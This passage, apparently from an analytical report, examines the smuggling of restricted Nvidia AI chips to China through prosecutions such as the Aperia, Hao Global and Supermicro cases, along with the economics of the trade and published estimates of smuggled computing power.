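| Shipping to Southeast Asia | The supplier, or a freight company that the buyer hires | None for a supplier who believes the buyer; US law for an exporter who knows the real destination |
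| Forwarding to China | A freight or logistics company | US law, which requires a licence for re-exports from third countries |
| Reselling in China | A distributor or broker | US law, but not Chinese law |

The United States is the only country whose law covers the whole smuggling chain, but many of the people in the chain live where US authorities cannot arrest them. Singapore can arrest people who place orders there, though its prosecutors have so far relied on Singapore's fraud law.

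Payments can reveal buyers who don't appear in the shipping papers. ALX Solutions, a California exporter, shipped to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China instead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. In another case, against the Texas company Hao Global, the owner received Chinese money through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. This made the payments appear to come from the same region as the supposed customers.

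### The Singapore fraud case

Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men on 27 February 2025. Alan Wei was the chief executive of Aperia International, and Aaron Woon was its head of sales. Police say the third man, Li Ming, controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life. Singapore Law Watch reports that the charges came after US officials began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third countries. The police inquiry covers 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

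The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the allegations. Between November 2023, when the second US rule took effect, and February 2025, Aperia's officers allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li allegedly told Supermicro that his company would keep the servers and lease them to other firms, which was believable because cloud companies do this. Grunewald and Aird had predicted in 2023 that fronts of this kind would be the cheapest way to smuggle in bulk.

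The servers went on to Malaysia, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Singapore's home affairs minister has said they may have contained Nvidia chips. The police statements don't give the chip model or the final destination. Prosecutors may not need either, because the fraud charges concern what the accused told the suppliers, so a conviction would not establish that any of the servers reached China.

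Malay Mail (2025) gives an estimated value of US$390 million for the case. The alleged personal gains are much smaller:

- Wei allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a S$55 million house and received another S$3.2 million in his bank accounts.
- Woon and the chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, allegedly received about S$1 million each.

If these sums don't overlap, they total about S$43 million (US$33 million), or between 8% and 9% of the servers' estimated value. That is slightly below the 10% to 20% profit that traders reportedly made on H100 servers in China in 2024. The comparison is loose because the US$390 million value is an early estimate and also covers Li's purchases. Still, it suggests that the company placing the orders took a fairly modest share and that other people earned the rest of the Chinese markup.

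The case has grown slowly. Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026, added fraud and money-laundering charges in July, and then charged the four companies, the first corporate defendants in the investigation. Police have blocked the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. On 6 July 2026, more than sixteen months after Wei first appeared in court, he and the Aperia companies said they would contest all the charges.

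### ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor

The first big cases to become public in 2025 involved small American companies that bought chips in the US and shipped them abroad. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, near Los Angeles. They founded it shortly after the October 2022 rule and, according to the complaint, exported restricted chips until July 2025. BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that the chips included H100s.

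Investigators compared export records with business records and company websites and found at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Then they searched the office and seized the partners' phones, which held messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. Most of this evidence came from records of shipments that had already left.

The Justice Department values the exports at tens of millions of dollars. It describes only one individual payment, $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, and doesn't say how many chips that covered, so the price per chip can't be calculated.

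In January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, Law360, 2026). That June a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for the same offence (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). Both reports match the ALX case in district and charge, and the first also matches it in value, so the defendant was probably Geng or Yang, though this is an inference.

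Prosecutors allege that Mathew Ho and Cham Li, the owners of Janford Realtor in Tampa, Florida, used the company as a front from September 2023 to November 2025 to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never sold any property. Ho, Li and a third man, Jin Chen, found customers in China before ordering the chips, according to Fortune (2025). The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. He was about to join Corvex, an AI cloud company, which withdrew its job offer after the indictment.

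According to The Edge Singapore, the group exported 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped the next two. The government wants to confiscate 50 H200s from the case. Maruccia writes in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the H200s reached China, which conflicts with the prosecutors' account.

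The defendants received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That total doesn't show what each A100 sold for, because the transfers funded the whole scheme, including the two exports that failed, and Maruccia mentions ten HP supercomputers among the goods. Dividing it by 400 chips gives $9,725 each, close to the usual legal price of an A100 and less than half of what Chinese distributors were asking in mid-2024. But the A100s may have accounted for well under $3.89 million, or the customers may have paid for part of them in some other way.

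How investigators first noticed Janford is unclear. The charges are still allegations, and the case appears to be unresolved.

### What Hao Global paid for its chips

The Hao Global case has the best price data of the three because the owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty and his plea agreement includes figures. Hsu founded the company in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, according to Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas. Over the next eight months he bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100s and H200s, and he paid $53 million. He received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

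The supplier was Lenovo, which says that Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The Wire China read the documents and describes two of the orders in detail. Hsu bought baseboards, the circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs and form the core of an AI server.

| Order | Agreed with Lenovo | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
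| October 2024, 60 baseboards | $10.8m | 480 H100s, assuming full boards | $22,500 |
| January 2025, 300 baseboards | $55.6m | 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s | about $23,200 |
| All purchases and attempts | $160.8m | more than 7,000 | under $23,000 |

These American prices show what the chips cost a smuggler who could pass as an ordinary customer, not what Chinese users paid. If the H100 still cost $22,500 in January, the H200s in the second order cost about $23,500 each, only 4% more. Both figures are a little below the $25,000 that The Wall Street Journal gave as the usual price of an H100 in 2024. Hsu evidently did not have to pay extra, at least to Lenovo, to get restricted chips out of the legal supply chain.

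Price ratios for whole servers understate the premium for getting around the controls, because buyers in China can get most parts other than the baseboard legally. In 2024, a smuggled H100 server cost about $100,000 more in China than a legal one elsewhere, or roughly a third of the price of a whole server. If the entire $100,000 is a markup on a $180,000 baseboard, the premium on the restricted part is about 56%.

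These figures don't clearly show Hsu's profit, because the money from China was about as much as he paid for the chips. In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired him $1.5 million, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. He seems to have been a purchasing agent who spent his customers' money and received his fee separately or out of a later payment.

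That arrangement changes who bears the risk of seizure. The break-even formula assumes that the smuggler pays for the server and loses the money if it doesn't arrive. If the customer pays in advance, the customer bears that loss, and the agent mainly risks losing his fee and going to prison. Seizures would then discourage buyers first, while prison sentences would matter more to the agents.

The first order reached Hong Kong through Singapore without much trouble. For the second, Hsu told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. In February 2025, BIS agents stopped his shipment in Atlanta and found false shipping information. He then turned to a network of warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Investigators found that five earlier shipments had gone through the warehouses to Canada, probably on their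 way to China.

That May, agents received a tip about Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, sent in an undercover officer and quietly removed the goods. The smugglers thought somebody had stolen them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered $1 million for their return, a team came to inspect the boxes, and the money arrived in a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came to collect the chips with three lorries, agents seized them for good. It was one of the largest known seizures, and it depended on an unpaid tip. Erich Grunewald told The Wire China that somebody had reported the shipment "out of the goodness of their heart", and he supports a bill in Congress that would pay whistleblowers for such information.

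The Justice Department says the operation seized more than $50 million of chips. Subtracting this from Hsu's $53 million wouldn't show how much got through, because the October order had already gone and some of the pallets on their way to New Jersey came from another vendor, in Massachusetts. The case therefore doesn't provide a loss rate to compare with the break-even rates.

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December, the day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Two other defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. Gong allegedly directed the relabelling, and Yuan allegedly organised the inspection before the ransom payment.

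Analysts disagree about how much a scheme of this size matters. Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, agrees that 7,000 chips are far too few for a frontier developer, which needs a hundred thousand or more, but he thinks they could still go to research institutions or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. He was also struck that the group had operated inside the United States, where law enforcement is most active, and asked how many similar groups there were.

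### Gains and punishments

| Case | Money described by the authorities | Maximum prison term | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | About S$43m in alleged criminal benefits | 20 years for each fraud charge | None; Wei and the Aperia companies contest the charges |
| ALX Solutions | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | 20 years on the original charge | One year and one day, probably for one of the two partners |
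| Janford Realtor | More than $3.89m received from China | 20 years for each export-control count | None known |
| Hao Global | $53m paid for chips | 10 years for Hsu and Gong, 20 for Yuan | None known; the court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026 |

The only sentence known from these cases, the one in the ALX case, is about one year in prison, though the official announcements emphasize the 20-year maximum. The break-even table for smugglers started with a penalty equal to the server's price outside China. "Tens of millions" means at least $20 million of chips, so the ALX sentence would be that large a penalty only for someone who valued a year in prison at $20 million, which very few people would. The effective penalty is even lower for someone deciding whether to start smuggling, because he may never be caught.

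At the 10% to 20% profit reported for H100 traders in 2024, the partners would have earned $2 million to $4 million on $20 million of chips. A year and a day in prison looks like a weak deterrent if the smuggler keeps that money, but courts can confiscate proceeds, and Singapore's police have already frozen more than the alleged criminal benefits in the Aperia case. Hsu was also warned in his plea agreement that he might lose his American citizenship and face deportation, according to CyberScoop.

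One prison sentence is far too few to establish a typical punishment, and Hsu's case involved more money than some whole smuggling networks. The sentence also came too late to affect prices in 2025. When the Financial Times recorded its B200 prices that July, US prosecutors had not yet announced the ALX arrests, and the first known sentence was eleven months away. Traders knew about the arrests in Singapore, and some knew about the seizures in Atlanta and New Jersey, but they could only guess how long anybody would spend in prison.

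## How many chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025

Investigators and reporters see only part of the trade, so any total must include a guess about the rest. CNAS published its estimate for 2024 in June 2025. Two estimates that run to the end of 2025 followed in spring 2026, one in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and one from Epoch AI.

All three use Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher sets a range for each uncertain quantity, and a computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the total and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and a 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The method shows how the uncertainties combine, but it can't correct a badly guessed range.

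### Vendors times chips per vendor

CNAS's main calculation uses estimates of how many vendors sold restricted chips into China in 2024 and how many chips each of them sold. CNAS based the number of vendors on the 70 or so distributors that The Wall Street Journal had found advertising online. Some of them may have had nothing to sell, and some big sellers may never advertise, so CNAS used a range from about half to about double that number, or 38 to 150 vendors. It assumed that each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

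The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips. Their product is 118,000 chips, not far below the published median of about 140,000. The difference presumably comes from a second pathway, in which one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. CNAS gave a 20% chance that smugglers were using both pathways, and a 5% chance that its whole framework was wrong.

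The weak point in CNAS's estimate is the number of chips per vendor. In CNAS's tally of news reports, the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips, close to the 12,500 that CNAS had forecast in 2023. CNAS used a higher figure because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few sellers of that size can sell more than all the others combined. That reasoning is sensible, but nobody knows how many such sellers there were, and the higher figure raises the total nearly eightfold.

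Brokers also sell to one another, so the same chip could count towards two vendors' sales. CNAS expects its numbers to understate the difficulties of smuggling, since it modelled how a large operation could succeed rather than how it could fail. However, it also cites a Chinese start-up founder who thought in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. This was one person's guess, though he took part in the market.

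The 90% interval runs from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips, as Epoch AI reports it.

### Epoch AI's list of alleged cases

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Its diversion estimate counts chips leaving the legal supply chain, and its resale estimate counts chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate begins with a list of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, which Epoch AI describes as almost 300,000. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this:

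- Supermicro, 141,000 H100e: US prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of the company's servers went to a pass-through company, which sent most of them on to China.
- Megaspeed, 111,000 H100e: this Singapore cloud company seems to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported.

The other ten cases total about 28,000 H100e. Epoch AI left out attempts that it knew had failed, so for the Janford Realtor case it counts only the 400 A100s that reached China, or 126 H100e. For Hao Global, it counts 1,776 H100s, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal. That is about a quarter of the chips that the company's owner bought or tried to buy.

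Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims. In its simulations, between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also assumes the reports are about 80% accurate overall.

### The detection rate

Epoch AI then accounts for undetected smuggling by dividing by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that authorities or journalists find out about. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, based on research on other crimes, with rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

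Epoch AI's report gives two ranges for this rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% and a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because 24.5% is the midpoint of 10% and 60% on a logarithmic scale, whereas the midpoint of 10% and 80% would be 28%.

The median result on the diversion side is about 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 24.5%, this implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged total remained after the reductions. The table divides the 130,000 and the unreduced total of 282,000 by different detection rates.

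| Detection rate | Total smuggled, from 130,000 H100e | Total smuggled, from 282,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

Raising the detection rate from 10% to 80% divides the estimated total by eight. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, but its diversion estimate doesn't support that much confidence. The 90% interval for that estimate starts at 180,000 H100e, and in the first column the total falls below 300,000 once the detection rate passes 43%.

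A fixed detection rate is also a poor assumption for this trade, because the estimate depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Without them, the list would have totaled 28,000 H100e, and dividing that by 25% gives only 113,000. If the true total was 530,000, the detection rate was about 5% before those cases came out and then jumped. It could jump again, because investigators may already know of other large schemes that aren't yet public. Epoch AI notes that in the Supermicro case, a long time passed between the government's hold on shipments to the pass-through company and the indictment.

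### Counting sales inside China

Like CNAS's estimate, the resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold. Epoch AI kept CNAS's range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 but widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, because fewer reporters counted sellers that year. It also mostly kept CNAS's range for sales per vendor, but for the months after the H20 ban it allowed for vendors selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year. This was to account for Gate of the Era, a distributor that had nearly $400 million of sales, according to the Financial Times.

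Prices give some support for higher volumes in those months. B200 servers cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May 2025, when they first became available in China in large quantities, and 3 million to 3.5 million by July, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Prices fell 12% to 25% while buyers were looking for a replacement for the H20, which suggests that supply was growing quickly. But early buyers may have paid extra to be first, so some of the fall could have happened without a large increase in supply.

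Some companies arrange their own smuggling without a broker. Epoch AI assumes about 82% of smuggled chips go through the brokers' market and scales the result up to include the rest. The median estimate on this side is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the combined figure is so high

Epoch AI estimates a combined median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It gives more weight to the diversion simulation, whose median is 530,000, but the combined median is much closer to the resale simulation's 700,000. This is because Epoch AI averages individual draws from the two simulations, not their medians.

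A small example shows the effect. Suppose each of two simulations has three equally likely results: 300,000, 500,000 and 1.2 million. The median of each is 500,000. Drawing once from each and averaging gives nine equally likely pairs, with these averages:

- 300,000 (one pair)
- 400,000 (two pairs)
- 500,000 (one pair)
- 750,000 (two pairs)
- 850,000 (two pairs)
- 1.2 million (one pair)

The median of the nine averages is 750,000 because a single very high draw pulls its pair's average well above 500,000, while a low draw can't pull one down nearly as far. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer. A result of 300,000 had a one-in-three chance in each simulation but has a one-in-nine chance in the average.

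Epoch AI's numbers behave in the same way. Averaging the medians with 60% of the weight on diversion gives about 600,000. Averaging independent draws with those weights gives roughly 660,000 and an interval of 290,000 to 1.5 million, almost exactly the published result. (This treats both estimates as lognormal, meaning that they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

The narrower interval matters more than the higher median. Averaging narrows the interval by assuming that errors on the two sides tend to cancel. That assumption is doubtful because five cases appear on both of Epoch AI's lists, and the Financial Times' billion dollars of servers may include some from the Supermicro case. One of the models could also be wrong, and averaging it with a better one wouldn't fix that. Taking each draw from one model or the other, with the same 60/40 weights, better reflects how uncertain the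 total is. This gives a median of about 590,000 and a wider interval, from about 190,000 to 1.9 million.

### Three estimates from much the same evidence

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Uses CNAS's figure | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
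| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

*Medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI's yearly medians don't add up to its total because medians of skewed estimates generally don't.*

The estimates differ partly because they assume different kinds of chip. CNAS thought about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, each worth roughly a third of an H100. ChinaTalk took CNAS's count and treated every chip as an H100 or the equivalent. Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Epoch AI's chip count for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its figure for computing power is 54% higher.

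ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. It calculated its interval for the two years combined by adding the endpoints of the yearly intervals, which is correct only if the estimates for both years are too high or both are too low.

The medians are within a factor of two of each other, but that is weak evidence that they're right. Epoch AI built its resale model on CNAS's, and ChinaTalk uses CNAS's result as its figure for 2024. For 2025, both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI draw on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case. Epoch AI also received feedback on its report from the researchers behind the other two estimates. If the CNAS range for sales per vendor is ten times too high, all three estimates are too high.

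Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 90,000 H100e at the 2024 price of a legal H100 server, or about 180,000 with the mix of chips and prices in the Supermicro case. Two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. But the gap covers only one route, and only goods declared as servers on arrival in China. It makes a two-year total below 100,000 H100e hard to believe, though it can't show whether the total was 300,000 or a million.

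### Did smuggling grow in 2025?

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by 66% from 2024 to 2025, and their computing power tripled. The increase in computing power is easier to believe than the increase in numbers, because smugglers could get B200s in 2025 and the Supermicro indictment describes diversions of them starting in April. The intervals for the number of chips in the two years overlap heavily, and part of the rise comes from Epoch AI's assumption that sales were higher in the months after the H20 ban.

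Epoch AI also splits its totals by quarter, but the split can't provide the volume data needed to tell a supply cut from a rise in demand. For 2024, Epoch AI divided the annual total according to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, which puts 18% of the smuggling in the first quarter and 33% in the last. For 2025, the split follows the assumptions about the H20 ban. Comparing these quarters with black-market prices would therefore mostly test Epoch AI's assumptions.

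### Share of the world's and China's computing power

At 660,000 H100e, smuggled chips would be roughly 3% of the world's stock of about 20 million H100e of AI computing power at the end of 2025. They would provide about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the time.

Smuggled chips make up a much larger share of China's own stock, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly a third. Its figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and Chinese factories, so the smuggled share would be about a fifth at the low end of the interval and 57% at the high end. ChinaTalk's median estimates put the share at a quarter, with 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips, 460,000 of legal imports and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips.

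These shares leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally permit. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1 million H100e, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. If rented chips are included, smuggled chips' share falls to 16% of the computing power China can use.

Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Including smuggled chips would raise their share to between 8% and 9%. If these estimates are right, the controls have kept China's share small even though they have failed to keep the best chips out.

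H100e also measures only how many calculations a chip can do, which undervalues the H20. The nearly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as 224,000 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. Smuggled chips therefore make up less of China's capacity for running models than for training them. CNAS estimated that in 2024 smuggled chips made up 6% of the computing capacity China acquired for running models and 10% of the capacity it acquired for training, with upper limits of 30% and 40%.

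### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia maintained in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, the Financial Times reported. It has also used the phrase "tall tales" to describe the AI company Anthropic's claims about chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*.

The large alleged schemes moved servers as ordinary freight, with false statements about the customer, so the servers' weight was no obstacle. Nvidia has a point that nobody could carry one through customs in a fake baby bump, since a packaged eight-GPU B200 server weighs nearly 150 kilograms.

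Nvidia argues more convincingly that smuggled hardware is a poor basis for a data centre. If the biggest Chinese developers avoid unsupported hardware for that reason, smaller customers would have had to buy most of the 660,000 H100e, which is a lot for them. According to ChinaTalk, it is also unclear how much of the smuggled hardware can work in large clusters.

The documented buyers are few as well. C4ADS (2026), published on September 9, 2026, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or around half a percent of the sum alleged in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and it believes its findings almost certainly understate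 the trade. Private companies, which probably buy most of the chips, don't have to publish their purchases.

The claim that there was no evidence no longer holds after the guilty plea in the Hao Global case. Nvidia also has reasons to play the problem down. CNAS points out that widespread smuggling could lead BIS to extend the ban to transit countries, where Nvidia would lose legal sales. Under US law, exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules willfully, so CNAS thinks chip companies have little incentive to find out where their products end up.

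Still, courts have confirmed only a small part of the alleged 282,000 H100e. Nvidia can fairly say that the larger figure, 660,000, is a model's estimate.

### No total for 2026

There appears to be no published estimate of how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2026. Epoch AI's figures stop at the end of 2025, and its report gives reasons to expect either more or less smuggling afterwards. Investigators had disrupted several major operations, which might reduce the flow. The US government had also formally loosened the controls, which would reduce demand for smuggled chips if legal ones arrived. As of April 2026, however, the approved H200s were still not shipping.

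## January to August 2026: the Supermicro charges and the doubling of server prices

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's strongest server cost only a little more in China than in the United States. An eight-GPU B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and around $500,000 in the United States, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. At the rate Reuters used, seven yuan to the dollar, the premium was 14%. If sellers' quotes included China's 13% value-added tax, there was almost no premium.

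That is surprisingly low. Chinese buyers had paid 30% to 50% extra for H100 servers in 2024. The B300 had been shipping only since September 2025 and no Chinese company could legally buy one, so early buyers should have been willing to pay an even higher premium. The most likely explanation is that smugglers were bringing in plenty of them. Reuters' sources gave the 4 million figure in April 2026, after prices had risen sharply, and may have remembered the old price as lower than it was, though Thubron's TechSpot article gives the same starting price.

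A 14% premium left smugglers about $71,000 a server before handling costs. Grunewald and Aird's higher estimate of those costs was $4,700 a chip, or $37,600 a server. At that rate, a smuggler would have lost money if more than about one server in 17 went missing, even ignoring the risk of prison. A smuggler who bought in bulk through a front company, with handling costs of $580 a chip, could have lost about one in nine and still broken even. People who kept selling at this price evidently expected nearly all their servers to arrive.

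### The H200: approved in Washington, held back in China

Chinese buyers also had a possible legal alternative. President Trump had said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Chinese customs then held them back, and at the end of April the chips still weren't shipping.

In January, black-market H200 servers cost about $330,000, according to press reports, which was 50% more than the official list price in China. This premium isn't comparable with the others in the price record, because it is measured against a Chinese list price at which nobody could get a server delivered.

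The list price works out at about $220,000, which also looks low for a whole server, since legal buyers had paid $280,000 to $300,000 for one with the older H100. Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas smuggler, agreed in early 2025 to pay Lenovo about $185,000 for each eight-chip baseboard, most of them with H200s. The $220,000 may be the price of a baseboard without the rest of the server. If so, the true premium was well below 50%. A black-market H200 server cost only 10% to 18% more than a legal H100 server had in 2024.

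The freeze probably affected black-market demand more than the H200's price. Companies that expected legal H200s had a reason to wait, just as the promise of H20 licences had slowed the market in July 2025. Once customs held the chips back, they had less reason to wait. A company that had to use the black market anyway could buy a B300 instead of an H200.

### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men connected with Supermicro, the Californian server maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them:

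- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, a co-founder of the company, who sat on its board and ran business development
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, a general manager in its Taiwan office
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer"

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the case, which servers to order. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its sites in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents described Company-1 as the end user.

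Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, but they don't claim that all of these reached China. Their firmest figure is for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went there.

That was about seven times the average pace of Company-1's purchases over the two years, and it came just after the H20 ban. If all the servers were B200s bought at a legal price of $350,000 each, $510 million would have paid for about 1,450 of them. A delivery of that size would help explain why B200 prices in China fell between May and July 2025, while demand was strong.

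An FBI official quoted in the announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", which doesn't fit the larger sum of $2.5 billion. Fewer than a thousand servers would have to cost over $2.5 million each to reach it. A total in the thousands is more plausible, and would match the thousands of non-working replicas that prosecutors say the defendants staged in Company-1's warehouses to make it look as if the servers had never left.

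Supermicro's own auditors visited in August 2025. They were meant to see replica servers, which anyone could have identified as fake by switching them on. Some of the replicas were still in use that December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect the purchases. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker relabelling the replicas before that inspection.

Supermicro's compliance staff had already put shipments on hold and ordered audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

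In the Hao Global and Aperia cases, the accused were outsiders who allegedly lied to a supplier. In the Supermicro case, two of the three accused worked for the supplier, and their motive may have been different. A broker profits from the difference between the Chinese price and the legal one, but a sales executive gains even from a sale at the ordinary price. Prosecutors say the aim was to "drive sales and generate revenues", though they haven't said what any of the three earned. Insiders with that motive would have had reason to keep supplying China even when the premium was as small as in late 2025.

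The reported buyers are also larger than in earlier cases. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the pass-through company was in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware. If the report is right, the black market supplied at least one large company as well as start-ups and universities that couldn't get chips any other way.

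### Pleas and trial dates

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, Bloomberg reported in *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun also pleaded not guilty at that hearing, and Judge Edgardo Ramos set the trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware. Liaw is free on a $5 million bond, and Chang remains a fugitive.

The November trial was postponed to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). In June, Liaw's lawyer told the court that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and that the company's response could produce documents material to the defence.

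Sun later changed his plea to guilty on four counts, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The March indictment had contained only the first three counts. The fourth may relate to the December inspection, during which Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer. His plea is part of an agreement with prosecutors, who haven't disclosed whether he will cooperate against the others. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

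Sun's conviction is the only one in the case so far. It makes the existence of a scheme much harder to dispute, but a plea to conspiracy doesn't establish that $2.5 billion of servers, or even $510 million, reached China. It also doesn't prove anything against Liaw, who faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious charge.

Supermicro isn't a defendant, as it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two. In August its independent directors finished an investigation and reported no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. Gerut points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) that the company gave few details of the findings. The company also dismissed some sales, technical support and business development staff for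 breaking its policies or code of conduct.

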